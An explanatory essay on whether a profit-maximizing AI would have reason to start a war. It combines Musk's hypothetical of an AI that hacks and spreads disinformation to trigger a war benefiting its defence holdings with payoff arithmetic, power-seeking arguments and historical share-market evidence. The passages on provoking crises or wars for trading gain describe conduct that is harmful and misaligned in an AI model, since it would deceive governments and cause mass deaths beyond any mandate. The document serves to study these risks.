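# Does pursuing profit alone reward war, crisis and other harm?

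## The portfolio that starts a war, and what it means for harm to pay

A narrow objective is a goal that counts one quantity, such as profit or the value of a portfolio, and gives no weight to anything else. People who worry about AI often point to such goals because a capable system might achieve one in a way its owners would never have approved. War is a common example. Some investments gain value when a war breaks out, so a system whose only goal is the value of its investments might have a reason to start one. Other writers expect that a system aiming to be rich for a long time would avoid war, because war wrecks the economy that most wealth depends on. Both predictions are partly claims about markets, and the long history of war, share trading and river pollution provides evidence on them.

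### Two opposite predictions

The best-known version of the worry comes from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilization, and later in the session he gave an example. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) outlines his scenario, in which an AI uses hacking and disinformation to trigger a war, and its investments in the defence industry go up. Musk called this "purely a hypothetical", according to the transcript that The Singju Post published. He took some details from a real incident in 2014, but GeekWire quoted him stressing that he did not think his version of it had occurred.

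Musk had already told the story in Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, in a clip published by Fortune (2016). He imagines a hedge fund, a private fund with wide freedom in what it may bet on, that wants its AI only to maximize the portfolio. He was more concerned that an AI would faithfully follow a badly chosen utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, than that it would develop a will of its own. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a think-tank commentary, makes the same point about obedience, using a company as its example. An AI told to maximize profits might work out that getting rid of regulatory oversight would help.

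Accounts of the 2017 scenario differ on who picks the investments. GeekWire described an AI in charge of a portfolio already heavy in defence shares. In the transcript, the AI itself buys defence shares, bets against companies that sell to consumers, and then starts the war. The transcript's version is much more worrying, because an AI that picks its own investments can arrange to gain from almost any event that moves prices, and then try to cause that event. An AI managing a portfolio someone else chose gains from a war only if the portfolio already holds investments that do well in one.

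People can have narrow objectives too. In the same session, Musk complained about cost-plus contracts, under which a government pays a contractor's costs plus a percentage. Doubling the cost doubles the profit, so good people become "cost maximizers". The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that researchers now put AI agents in charge of simulated businesses.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the opposite prediction. It imagines an AI far stronger than humanity that wants resources and gives zero weight to human welfare, and argues that even this AI would hold back if it were dominant and patient enough. The argument draws on the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. People stop producing when a ruler takes everything, so a ruler who expects to stay in power does better with a moderate tax. Olson called this ruler's stake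 in the country's output an "encompassing interest", and Thompson's AI has the same interest in humanity's output. In this model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot flee to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted.

The argument assumes that the AI needs what people produce. *AGI and War*, a reply to the economist Garett Jones, challenges that assumption. Jones had observed that powerful countries today mostly trade with weak ones instead of destroying them. *AGI and War* argues that they do so because most of the value in an economy comes from people, who are hard to steal, and that once machines can do the work cheaply, the valuable things left are land and minerals, which an army can take. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems have a reason to behave well while they rely on humans to restore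 them after failures, but that this reason weakens as they learn to manage alone.

Those objections concern AI systems much more powerful than a trading program. A more immediate difficulty is that an ordinary fund does not necessarily lose money when the economy is harmed. Thompson's dominant AI has a claim on everything humanity makes, so it cannot hurt the economy without hurting itself. A fund, however, owns only some assets and can bet against others, so the effect on it depends on which assets it has chosen.

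### Shares, short positions and net exposure

A share is a part-ownership of a company. Its price depends largely on the profits investors expect the company to make, so news can move it long before any profit arrives. Shares in a missile maker, for example, can rise the same day investors come to expect large orders. An index combines the prices of many shares into one figure. A broad index, such as the S&P 500 in the United States, measures the value of a whole share market, and an index fund lets an investor own a small piece of every company in the index.

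*Stock Purchases and Sales*, a guide from the US share-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes investors who own a share as "long" that share. They gain when the price rises. A short position is a bet that gains when the price of an asset falls. The usual method, described in the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales*, is to sell a borrowed share. A trader might borrow a share, sell it for $50, wait for the price to drop to $40, buy a share back and return it to the lender. The trader keeps the $10 difference, less fees. If the price climbs to $70, the trader loses $20.

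An investor's exposure to an asset is the amount of money staked on its price, positive for a long position and negative for a short one. Net exposure is how much the whole portfolio, including bets against assets, gains or loses when an event moves prices. It can differ sharply from what a list of holdings would suggest. For example, a fund that owns shares in a hundred peaceful businesses may still profit from a war because of one large short position.

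Net exposure measures only the fund's own gains and losses, so it leaves out externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a decision and that the decider does not pay or receive. Musk told the governors that the price of gasoline does not include the harm that burning it does to the atmosphere and oceans, and he compared this to letting anybody dump garbage for free. Thompson likens pollution to theft because the polluter uses up something others value without paying them for it. In the portfolio scenario, the externality is the war itself, since the fund's accounts do not include the deaths or other people's losses on shares the fund does not own.

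### The payoff test

Whether a harmful act pays, for an agent with a narrow financial objective, comes down to one inequality. The act pays when

> the sum of (exposure to each asset × its price change) − expected penalty − cost of acting > gain from the best harmless alternative.

The relevant price changes are those the act would cause, adjusted for the chance that it fails. A price rise that was coming anyway gives the agent no reason to act. The expected penalty is the punishment multiplied by its probability. The cost of acting is what the agent spends on causing the harm, and the harmless alternative is what it could have earned honestly with the same money and time.

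Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) makes a broader comparison of this sort for AI systems that might seize power. Carlsmith argues that an AI's best "rogue" option has to beat its best option within the rules, given the odds of success, the gains from success and the consequences of failure. Having some incentive to do harm is not enough. His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company, with even odds of getting away with it. If she succeeded, she would have to live on the run. She may also like her present job and dislike lying and stealing. An agent that counts only portfolio value has no such dislike to weigh, so its decision rests on something close to the inequality above.

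How much an investor gains or loses from a war depends on its holdings, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a war would raise defence shares by 20%, cut consumer shares by 20% and cut all other shares by 10%. Defence companies make up 5% of the broad index, consumer companies 25% and the rest 70%, so the index would fall by 11%. An index fund has $100 million spread across the whole market. A hedge fund has bought $100 million of defence shares and shorted $100 million of consumer shares.

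| | Defence shares | Consumer shares | Other shares | Net exposure to the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price change | +20% | −20% | −10% | |
| Index fund: exposure | +$5m | +$25m | +$70m | |
| Index fund: gain or loss | +$1m | −$5m | −$7m | **−$11m** |
| Hedge fund: exposure | +$100m | −$100m | $0 | |
| Hedge fund: gain or loss | +$20m | +$20m | $0 | **+$40m** |

The same war costs the index fund $11 million and earns the hedge fund $40 million, so only the hedge fund could profit from bringing it about. Suppose that bringing it about costs the hedge fund $5 million, and that the fund has a 10% chance of a punishment that would cost it $200 million, which gives an expected penalty of $20 million. Its expected profit is then $15 million. If honest investing would have earned $8 million over the same period, the war pays.

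Small changes in these assumptions reverse the result. If the chance of punishment rises to 15%, the expected penalty becomes $30 million, leaving an expected profit of $5 million, which is less than honest investing earns. Above 17.5%, the fund loses money on average. If the chance of punishment stays at 10% but the provocation has only an even chance of leading to war, the expected trading gain halves to $20 million and the fund loses $5 million on average. Real defence shares also may not rise as much as the example assumes.

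The index fund could also come to profit from the war. If it added a side bet of $30 million on defence shares and $30 million against consumer shares, the bet would earn $12 million in the war and turn the fund's $11 million loss into a $1 million gain, even though most of its money would still be in the broad economy. If the whole market were worth $10 trillion, the war would wipe out $1.1 trillion of it, and the hedge fund would bear none of that loss.

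Punishment can deter a software agent with a narrow objective only if it lowers the quantity that objective measures. Imprisoning the fund's manager does not by itself lower the portfolio's value. Thompson suggests sanctions that could affect an AI more directly: fines, caps on its electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, or forfeiture of a bond it had posted for good behaviour. In Thompson's model, these deter the AI only if people would carry them out, which requires that punishing the AI leave them better off than tolerating the harm. If carrying out a threat would hurt them more than the original offence, the expected penalty can be near zero, however severe the threat sounds.

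### Three questions that people run together

Musk's scenario, in which an AI with a profit goal starts a war, contains three claims, and each can be true or false without the others.

One question is whether harm raises the objective. For a portfolio, this depends mostly on net exposure. In the example, harm raises the hedge fund's value but not the index fund's, although both aim to make more money. The instruction to maximize a portfolio therefore does not settle whether war is attractive. The reply about long horizons has the same gap, since an agent can live a long time on assets that do well when others do badly.

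Another question is whether harm is more profitable than the honest alternatives. Opinions differ on how attractive a powerful AI would find good behaviour. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier essay by Carlsmith, put the value of the "best benign alternatives" to such an AI very close to zero, because its values would hardly overlap with human ones. That is less plausible for an AI whose goal is profit, since honest business also makes money, sometimes a lot of it. But the comparison matters only when the agent has to choose. A fund gives up little by adding the war trade if it can borrow enough to keep its ordinary investments as well.

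The agent also has to be able to cause the harm. A grain dealer with full warehouses gains from a drought but can't cause one. Musk suggested that an AI could start a war with fake news, forged emails and false press releases, which assumes that the AI is skilled enough and governments are gullible enough. Carlsmith adds some less obvious requirements. The agent has to come across the harmful plan when it searches for options, and then stick to it. Its goal also has to extend far enough into the future to include the payout. A program that must close all its trades by evening can't profit from a war that takes months to provoke. "Optimize my retirement portfolio", one of Carlsmith's examples of a task with a longer horizon, allows far more time. The war scenario therefore needs a long horizon, which the reassuring argument also relies on.

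A more capable agent fails less often, spends less on the attempt and is more likely to escape punishment. Carlsmith considers the extreme case of an AI that could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Such an AI would have almost no risk of failure, so takeover would need only a slight advantage over its best peaceful option to be worth attempting. For much less capable AIs, the size of the gain and the risk of punishment still matter. Share prices from past wars are evidence about the size of the gain, but not about whether an AI could bring about a war.

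## What war does to a country's share market over the following years

A war on a country's own soil usually does lasting damage to its share market, while a war it fights abroad does much less. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence, covering 60 economies and the wars of 1870 to 2023. Its results help with the payoff test because they indicate which broad indexes lose from a war and by roughly how much.

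### Measuring where a war happens and how bad it is

Federle and colleagues sort countries into three groups for each war. A war site experiences military action on its own soil, a belligerent takes part without being a war site, and a third country takes no part. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Israel were war sites, since each suffered ground fighting or missile attacks. The United States and ten other coalition members were belligerents. The researchers use present-day borders. Italy and the Ottoman Empire fought their 1911 war mostly in what is now Libya, so Libya is the war site, and Italy and Turkey are belligerents.

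Existing databases listed who fought in each war but not where. For wars between states, the researchers located 1,737 battles using military encyclopedias and other histories. They added up the dead, missing, wounded and captured in each country, then divided by the country's pre-war population to get the intensity of the war there. A small country can score very high if large foreign armies fight in it. Slovenia, where Italy and Austria-Hungary fought a series of battles in the First World War, has the highest score. As a check, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4 where major battles had taken place. Its answers included 58 war sites that they had not listed, and they found evidence of fighting in five of them.

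The full list has 694 cases of a war starting in a country. About a third are wars between states, and the rest are mostly civil wars, colonial wars and wars of independence. The list leaves out naval battles and fighting on remote islands, so the United States never appears as a war site, despite Pearl Harbor and the battles in Alaska's Aleutian Islands.

To estimate the effects, the researchers ran a separate regression for each year after a war's start, up to the eighth. For a war site, each one has roughly this form:

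> change in the outcome since the year before the war = effect × war intensity + controls + unexplained remainder

The outcome can be output, consumer prices or a share index. The controls include the country's usual growth rate and the outcome's changes over the previous four years, so the results measure departures from the country's trend. Belligerents and third countries have separate effects, which depend on the size of the war site or on how much they trade with it. The published results assume casualties equal to 2% of the war site's population, which is about average.

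### What happens after an average war

| | Output | Consumer prices | Share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| War site | Nearly 10% below trend after 4 years | About 20% above trend after 6 years | About 20% below trend after 6 years |
| Belligerent | On trend | Rise somewhat faster | Holds up best |
| Average third country | Slightly below trend | Rise somewhat faster | Loses less than half as much as the war site's |

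The average war lasts three years, but the war site's output is still about 5% below trend after eight years and takes about twelve to recover. Its stock of buildings, machinery and other capital shrinks by more than 4%. War sites on the winning side also lose output, though less than those on the losing side.

A share index 20% below trend can still be higher than it was before the war. An index that normally grows by 5% a year would gain 34% in six years, so ending 20% below that trend would leave it 7% above its starting point. Shorting the index would then lose money, but a fund that also bought shares in a similar country at peace could profit from the gap between the two. Federle and colleagues found that war-site shares respond only weakly at first, which suggests that investors do not fully foresee the damage. A fund might therefore have time to place such a bet after the war starts,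 if the war site's exchange stays open.

The estimate for shares is less certain than the one for output. The researchers had output data for 206 cases of a war starting in a war site, but share data for only 23, from a database of 18 advanced economies. They also do not say in the main article whether the share index is adjusted for inflation. If it is not, shareholders lose more than the index shows, because consumer prices are 20% above trend by the same point. The purchasing power of the shares would then be about a third below trend.

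Belligerents probably do better than war sites because they get the military orders without the destruction. The increase in military spending starts at about 1% of GDP and peaks at about 2.5% in the fourth year, and it is almost the same in both groups. In belligerents, this extra demand seems to offset the war's harm to trade.

Third countries suffer mainly through trade. If a country's imports from the war site were worth 3% of its GDP before the war, its output falls by about 2%, its consumer prices rise and its shares do poorly. A country with no such imports, and no border with the war site, is largely unaffected. Germany's imports from France were worth about 2% of German GDP in 2023, and Canada's imports from the United States about 15% of Canadian GDP. The likely cause is a shortage of supply. The war site produces and exports less, so its customers must pay more or go without. A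 shared border lowers share prices beyond the effect of trade, perhaps because investors fear that the fighting will spread.

### Whether the war is the cause

War may be more likely in a country whose economy is already in trouble, so a decline that began before the war could be wrongly blamed on it. Federle and colleagues found signs of this in civil wars and other wars within states, where growth slowed and inflation rose before the fighting, but found no such pattern before wars between states.

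The researchers then read historical accounts of every war between states in their data and identified six in which short-term economic trouble was an important motive. One was the Falklands War of 1982, which Argentina's military government began after failing to carry out economic reforms. When the researchers removed those six wars, past growth and inflation did not help predict which countries would become war sites, and the estimated effects of war barely changed.

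The researchers conclude, with some caveats, that their estimates can be read as causal. For example, if an attacker chose a target because it expected the target to grow stronger, the estimates would understate the damage. The tests also use growth and inflation, not share prices, so the evidence that war causes the fall in shares is less direct.

### The American record

Articles for investors often give a much more cheerful account of war, based on the United States. Fortune (2020) and Axios' *When war pays dividends* (2020) give these gains, before inflation:

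| War and period | Change in US shares |
|---|---|
| Second World War, 1939–45 | +50% |
| Korean War, 1950–53 | Almost +60% |
| Vietnam War, 1965–73 | +43% |
| Iraq War, first ten months from the 2003 invasion | +32% |

The figures depend heavily on their start dates and on whether they include dividends, the cash that companies pay to shareholders. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, rose by only about 20% during the Korean War, so the figure of almost 60% probably includes dividends. Fortune's combined gain of 115% for the two world wars implies that shares rose by about 43% in the first. However, *Sector and Factor Performance in Wartime*, from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, counts the First World War from 1917, when the United States joined, and reports a net fall. Together these figures suggest that the gains came while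 the country was neutral.

After inflation, American shareholders did about as well in wartime as they usually did. CFA Institute's *What Happens to the Market if America Goes to War?* (2013) compared four wars, from the Second World War to the Gulf War, with the whole period from 1926 to 2013. Large companies' shares returned 11.4% a year during the wars, against 10% over the whole period, but inflation was also higher during the wars, at 4.4% against 3%. A reader who commented on the article worked out from its table that the real return, meaning the gain in what the money can buy, was 7% a year in both cases.

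The United States is also an unusual case, because nearly all of its wars since 1870 took place elsewhere. That makes it a belligerent in Federle and colleagues' terms, and belligerents' shares hold up best. The Civil War doesn't fit this pattern, because US shares rose during it even though the fighting was on American soil. But most of that fighting was in the South, far from the main share market in New York.

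### Why US shares were calmer in wartime

US share prices have also fluctuated less in wartime than in peacetime. The economist William Schwert pointed this out in 1989 and found it surprising, since wars make inflation and industrial production much more erratic. *Stock Volatility and the War Puzzle* (Cortes, Vossmeyer and Weidenmier, 2022) measured these fluctuations by the standard deviation of daily returns within each month, which averaged 0.632 in months of conflict and 0.882 in months of peace. The wartime average was still lower after excluding the Great Depression and the 2008 financial crisis from the peacetime figures.

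Their explanation is military demand. A company with a large government contract has a fairly predictable income, so investors have less reason to keep revising their estimates of what its shares are worth. In the Second World War, such contracts reached much of American industry. Of the 30 companies in the Dow in 1939, 14 had more than doubled their sales by 1944.

Cortes and colleagues tested this explanation with more than a century of data on US military spending. When defence took up a larger share of federal spending, volatility tended to be lower in the following months, a pattern that held in all ten historical periods they examined. The effect was strongest for steel and coal companies, which supplied the materials for weapons and ships. They found no reduction for finance, book and beer companies.

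Analysts' profit forecasts provide a more direct test. After the September 2001 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts came to agree more closely about the future profits of companies that relied on government contracts, compared with other companies. This did not happen after the Gulf War or the 1999 Kosovo war, when the US defence budget was shrinking. Investors therefore seem to respond to the orders they expect a war to bring.

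The explanation also depends on factories surviving. Cortes and colleagues contrast the United States with Britain, where wars often damaged factories and other property, and share prices swung more sharply. Low volatility doesn't guarantee a high return. It would most benefit a fund that invests borrowed money, because sudden losses can force such a fund to sell.

### The markets that disappeared

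Long-run averages can mislead when they leave out the failures, an error called survivorship bias. Suppose nine of ten share markets double in value and the other is wiped out. The average gain among the survivors is 100%, but someone who invested equally in all ten would have gained only 80%.

According to Investment Officer, a financial news outlet, the records that Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton keep for their yearbook of investment returns show total losses in Russia in 1917, in China in 1949 and in Russia again in 2022. The first two followed communist revolutions, Russia's during the First World War and China's at the end of a civil war. The third followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and fell on foreign investors, who could no longer sell their Russian shares, while trading among Russians resumed within weeks. Russia was doing most of its fighting on Ukrainian soil, so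 a war fought abroad can still be disastrous for some shareholders in the country fighting it.

*The Price of War* uses share data from 18 economies, not including Russia or China. Its average loss of 20% in war sites therefore leaves out two of the worst cases, and the true average may be larger.

To avoid judging shares by the American experience alone, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) collected price indexes for 39 markets in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*. They found that US shares gained 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, the most of any country, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, a dollar would grow to about $23 at the American rate and to less than $2 at the median rate. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives a median of 1.5%, so the size of the gap depends on the data. The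 summary describes the United States as the exception in a world where financial crises, expropriation and war often disrupted markets.

Jorion and Goetzmann had hardly any data on dividends from before 1970, so Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2006), in *The Worldwide Equity Premium*, advised caution about how exceptional American returns were. But they also pointed out that shares look better than they were because researchers tend to use easily available data, which often skips wars and their aftermath. For 16 countries, they compared the most widely cited earlier source with their own records for 1900 to 2000. The earlier sources covered periods when returns were an average of 3 percentage points a year higher. One British index began in 1919, so it left out the losses of the First World War but included the recovery.

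Holding shares for decades does not remove the risk of loss. LeCompte summarizes a 2020 study in which Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty simulated 30-year investments using returns from 39 countries between 1841 and 2019, including periods when markets closed. The chance of losing money after inflation was 12.1%, compared with close to zero using US data alone.

### What the holder of an index would want

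Someone who owns the index of a single country has a strong financial reason to avoid war at home, and also has reason to avoid war in neighbouring countries and major trading partners. If the country stays out of a distant war and trades little with the place where it is fought, its share prices barely move, so the holder has no financial reason to start or prevent that war.

Whether war benefits shareholders is less clear when the country fights abroad. In the American case, shares rose 1.4 percentage points a year faster than usual in wartime, but inflation was higher by the same amount. An AI told to maximize the dollar value of a US index fund would find a small gain in that record, but one told to maximize the fund's real value would find none. Four wars are too few to show that the gain would recur, and even a modest expected penalty could outweigh it. Under either instruction, the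 AI would probably do better to collect the usual return without trying to cause a war.

Someone who holds a world index owns shares in companies on every side of a war. In *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) count both world wars among the six worst episodes for large share markets since 1900. Smaller threats seem to matter much less. The same researchers found no relationship between an index of geopolitical threats and world share returns over the following month or year.

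Since US shares now make up about 62% of the world market, a war's effect on a world index depends heavily on how American shares respond. Suppose the United States fights in a country that makes up 3% of the index. Shares there end up 20% below trend, shares in third countries 8% below, and US shares stay on trend. The world index loses about 3.4%, mostly from the fall in third countries. US shares would have to rise about 5.5% above trend to offset this. Federle and colleagues found that belligerents' shares hold up relatively well, but not that they make such gains.

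A world index therefore gives its holder a reason to avoid large wars, but a much weaker reason to avoid many smaller ones. The index weights countries by the value of their listed companies, not by their population. A war in a poor country with few listed companies and little foreign trade could kill a great many people and hardly change the index.

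## How markets price a war before, at and after its outbreak

US shares rose by 32% in the ten months after the invasion of Iraq began in 2003, but investors had already been marking shares down for about six months because they expected the war. A trade gains only from price changes that come after it, so someone who hopes to profit from a war needs to know when prices move as well as how far.

### A price already includes the war people expect

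Suppose a broad index would stand at 100 if peace were certain and at 80 if war were certain. Investors who are unsure will pay something in between. If they put the chance of war at p and care only about the average outcome, then

> index = (1 − p) × 100 + p × 80 = 100 − 20p

| Chance of war | Index | Change since the previous step | Further fall if war comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 | | 16 |
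| 60% | 88 | −8 | 8 |
| 100% | 80 | −8 | 0 |

The war lowers the share index by 20 points in total, but only 8 of them on the day it starts. The index had already lost 4 points before the crisis began and another 8 as the crisis grew. If investors had thought war 95% likely by the day before it started, the index would have fallen just 1 point at the outbreak, and anyone who looked only at that day would conclude that war hardly affects share prices.

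A trader with no special knowledge can't expect to gain by shorting this index at 96. There is a 20% chance of gaining 16 points and an 80% chance of losing 4, which average out to zero. But if an agent can secretly raise the true chance of war to 50%, it expects to gain 6 points, because it is equally likely to gain 16 or lose 4. Its profit comes from the gap between the true chance of war and the chance other investors assume. The agent would therefore gain little by starting a war that everyone already expects.

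The agent may be able to profit without a war. If it provokes a crisis that convinces investors that the chance of war has risen from 20% to 60%, it can close its short position at 88 and gain 8 points, half of what a war would have earned it. It would keep that gain even if the crisis then passed and the index recovered.

### A bet on Saddam Hussein

Share prices move for many reasons, so it is usually hard to tell how much of a fall comes from fear of war. To measure that fear before the invasion of Iraq, Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, used the price of a contract on a betting website. The contract, called the "Saddam Security", paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date and nothing otherwise, so a price of $7.50 implied a 75% chance that he would be gone. The researchers treated this as the chance of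 war because experts thought he was unlikely to leave without one.

By early February 2003, people had traded only about $78,000 worth of the contract that ran until June. But its price closely followed the "Saddameter", a running estimate of the odds of invasion by the journalist William Saletan, who did not know the betting existed. The price also responded sensibly to news.

The researchers compared changes in the contract's price with changes in the S&P 500 from September 2002 to February 2003. Over periods of five trading days, a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of war accompanied a fall of about 1.5% in the index. At that rate, going from no chance of war to certainty would lower US share prices by about 15%. This is an extrapolation, since the price of the June contract implied a chance of between 37% and 80% throughout. The estimate also depends on the method, as day-to-day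 changes gave a fall of 1.1% for each 10 points, while comparing the levels of the two prices gave 2.6%.

A 15% loss is surprisingly large for a war that forecasters expected to reduce output by at most about 2%. The prices of put options help to explain it. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, and investors buy it as insurance because it gains value when the asset's price falls. Leigh and colleagues used option prices to estimate the odds investors gave to different outcomes of a war: a 70% chance that shares would lose up to 15%, a 20% chance of a loss between 15% and 30%, and a 10% chance of a larger loss. Investors seem to have expected a fairly mild effect but feared a disaster, such as a chemical or biological attack. These estimates assume that investors do not pay extra for insurance against disaster. If they do, the true odds of the worst outcomes were lower.

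News about Iraq moved both the contract's price and share prices; betting on the contract did not itself cause shares to fall. In *The Effects of War Risk on US Financial Markets*, Rigobon and Sack compared days with important war news to days without it, so they did not need a betting contract. They also found that a greater risk of war lowered share prices and raised the price of oil.

A trader could have made more by betting on particular industries than by betting against the broad index. For each 10-point rise in the chance of war, shares in gold-mining companies gained about 4.8% and airline shares lost about 3.8%. A fund that bought gold-mining shares and shorted an equal value of airline shares would have gained about 8.6% of the value of either position, compared with 1.5% from shorting the S&P 500.

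The Harvard Crimson's *Study Finds Heavy Cost of War* reported an estimate by Justin Wolfers, one of the researchers, that by the middle of March share prices already reflected about 95% of the war's effect, a loss of $1.1 trillion.

### The war puzzle

US shares rose when the invasion began on 20 March, though they should have slipped slightly if Wolfers was right. In *The war puzzle*, Brune, Hens and colleagues (2014) found that in other wars too, shares fell as war became more likely, then rose when it broke out.

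No betting contract like the Saddam Security existed for earlier wars, so the researchers counted each day's *New York Times* articles containing both "war" and the name of the country concerned. They tested this method on Iraq, where the daily count followed both the betting contract and the Saddameter fairly well. For each war with a long enough build-up, they then checked whether US shares tended to fall when the number of articles rose.

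They studied the outbreak itself differently. They fitted a single step up or down in the index over a window of 51 trading days and chose the date for the step that fitted best. For Iraq, that date was 18 March 2003, the day after President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave the country.

The wars came from a list of the six that had cost the United States most since the start of the Second World War. Two of them began in two stages, which makes eight outbreaks:

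| Outbreak | Expected? | US shares as war became more likely | US shares at the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany invades Poland, 1939 | Yes | Fell | Rose |
| Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, 1941 | No | | Fell nearly 3% in a day |
| North Korea invades South Korea, 1950 | No | | Fell nearly 5% |
| The United States escalates in Vietnam, 1965 | Yes | Fell | Rose |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 1990 | No | | Fell about 5.7% within a week |
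| US-led forces attack Iraq, 1991 | Yes | Fell | Rose |
| The United States attacks Afghanistan, 2001 | Yes | Build-up too short to test | Rose |
| The United States invades Iraq, 2003 | Yes | Fell | Rose |

Share prices fell after surprise attacks because the chance of war jumped to 100% from something much lower. But even a few days before Pearl Harbor, 52% of Americans in a Gallup poll expected war with Japan in the near future, so share prices had probably fallen somewhat before the attack.

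The rises are harder to explain. In the two-state example, the outbreak of an expected war can cause a small fall or no change, but never a rise. Brune and colleagues considered several explanations and rejected most of them. Military spending that helped US companies wouldn't explain why German and Japanese shares also rose early in the 1991 war, and the prospect of that spending should have lifted US shares before the war too. Hopes of a quick victory don't fit 1939, when few people expected a short war. Relief that Iraq had not used weapons of mass destruction can't explain a rise that came before Iraq could have used them.

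The explanation that survived is that investors dislike uncertainty enough to prefer a definite war to a probable one. The researchers measured uncertainty by the variance, which shows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. With two outcomes,

> variance = p × (1 − p) × (value in peace − value in war)²

This is zero when either peace or war is certain, and highest when the odds are even. Suppose investors in the earlier example take 0.1 points off the index for each unit of variance:

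| Chance of war | Average outcome | Variance | Deduction | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 | 64 | 6.4 | 89.6 |
| 60% | 88 | 96 | 9.6 | 78.4 |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The index now falls by 11.2 points, to 78.4, as the crisis grows and rises by 1.6 when the war starts, even though the war does as much damage as before. But 78.4 is less than the index would be worth in either outcome. Anyone who bought at that price would be certain to gain, so buyers should push it back above 80. Real crises have more than two possible outcomes, which makes the bargain less obvious, but dislike of uncertainty is still a strange explanation for the behaviour of professional investors.

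The evidence for the puzzle is also thin, consisting of five rises in US share indexes, all during wars fought far from the American mainland. The researchers note that Vietnam had no distinct outbreak, and that they could not study share markets in most of the countries where the fighting took place. Their method for dating the rises is also loose. In 1991 the best-fitting date was 4 February, 18 days after the bombing began. They measure each rise as the difference between average prices before and after its date, so it can include several weeks of good news from the battlefield.

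Even so, the results suggest that in all five expected wars, a fund that shorted US shares at the outbreak would probably have lost money over the next few weeks. To profit, it would have had to open the position early in the crisis and close it before the war began.

### When investors do not see a war coming

Prices reflect only the dangers investors have thought about. In *Earning from History*, Ferguson (2008) examined the London and New York markets around the two world wars and the early Cold War, and concluded that the First World War caught investors off guard. Close economic ties between countries had not prevented the war.

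Share and bond prices barely moved when an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, according to MoneyWeek's *Prepare for financial meltdown*, which summarizes an earlier version of Ferguson's argument. Another summary, from History News Network, adds that the financial press did not raise the possibility of war until 22 July. By early August so many investors wanted to sell that exchanges around the world had to close. London's did not reopen until the end of the year. Ferguson believes that if the exchanges had stayed open, prices would have fallen further than in the Wall Street crash of 1929.

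Investors can judge the risk of war correctly and still be shocked when it breaks out. If they had correctly put the chance of war at 5%, the index in the earlier example would have stood at 99, and the war would still have been a terrible surprise. But the press's silence for more than three weeks after the assassination suggests that many investors had not seriously considered a general war. Ferguson doubts that experience reliably protects investors, because weapons and financial rules change between major wars and a generation of peace can make people complacent.

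An unexpected war would be the most profitable kind to bet on, because prices beforehand would reflect almost none of the loss. But the winnings would be hard to collect. A trader who had shorted shares in London in July 1914 could not have bought them back on the exchange for about five months, and the people who owed the trader money might have been ruined.

A trader can also hold a position for too long. Ferguson notes that the Dow fell as much as 14% after the September 2001 attacks, then regained its earlier level in just over two months. US shares went on to rise strongly until 2007, despite the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He attributes the worldwide boom of those years mainly to economic growth, plentiful credit and a larger share of income going to owners of capital, which together outweighed political worries.

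### US shares and oil during the 2026 war on Iran

Something similar happened in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. US shares fell in March but were setting records again from mid-April. They reached another record on 8 May, which International Business Times' *S&P 500 Hits New All-Time High And Hits Longest Weekly Streak* (2026) attributed to a strong jobs report and good company profits.

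The fighting stopped and restarted several times, so accounts can differ on when the war ended:

- By 19 June, a ceasefire had reopened the Strait of Hormuz after months of disruption, as India TV News' *Iran signals greater control over Strait of Hormuz, asks ships to register* (2026) reported.
- The two sides clashed over the strait again within a week, then agreed to stop, according to The Irish Times' *US and Iran agree to stop attacking each other* (2026).
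- In early July, President Donald Trump declared the ceasefire over. Oil rose by 6% and US shares fell, according to CBS News' *Stocks slump, oil surges after Trump says Iran ceasefire is over*.
- On 15 July, the United States restored its blockade of Iranian ports in response to Iranian attacks on ships. Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026) notes that the strait carries a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas in peacetime.
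- In late July, both sides paused their attacks. Oil fell, but US shares hardly reacted, according to ABC News' *Stocks drift on Wall Street and crude oil prices drop* (2026).

None of these pauses settled the conflict. On 9 September, Reuters' *S&P 500 ends down as oil tops $100 per barrel* (2026) still described the war as in its seventh month. New attacks on ships in the strait raised the price of oil again at the start of December. Anyone who dated the end of the war to the June ceasefire would wrongly treat the next few months of share prices as a response to peace.

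Oil prices show the war's effect most clearly. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose from $72 a barrel before the war to nearly $110 in mid-September (Choe, *Wall Street holds near its record after Brent oil falls below $100*, 2026). On 2 December it was $95.33, about a third above its pre-war price (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues*, 2026). The effect was much bigger than the $10 a barrel that Leigh and colleagues had estimated for the Iraq war. Iraq then supplied only about 3% of the world's oil, whereas fighting around the strait threatened the exports of several countries at once.

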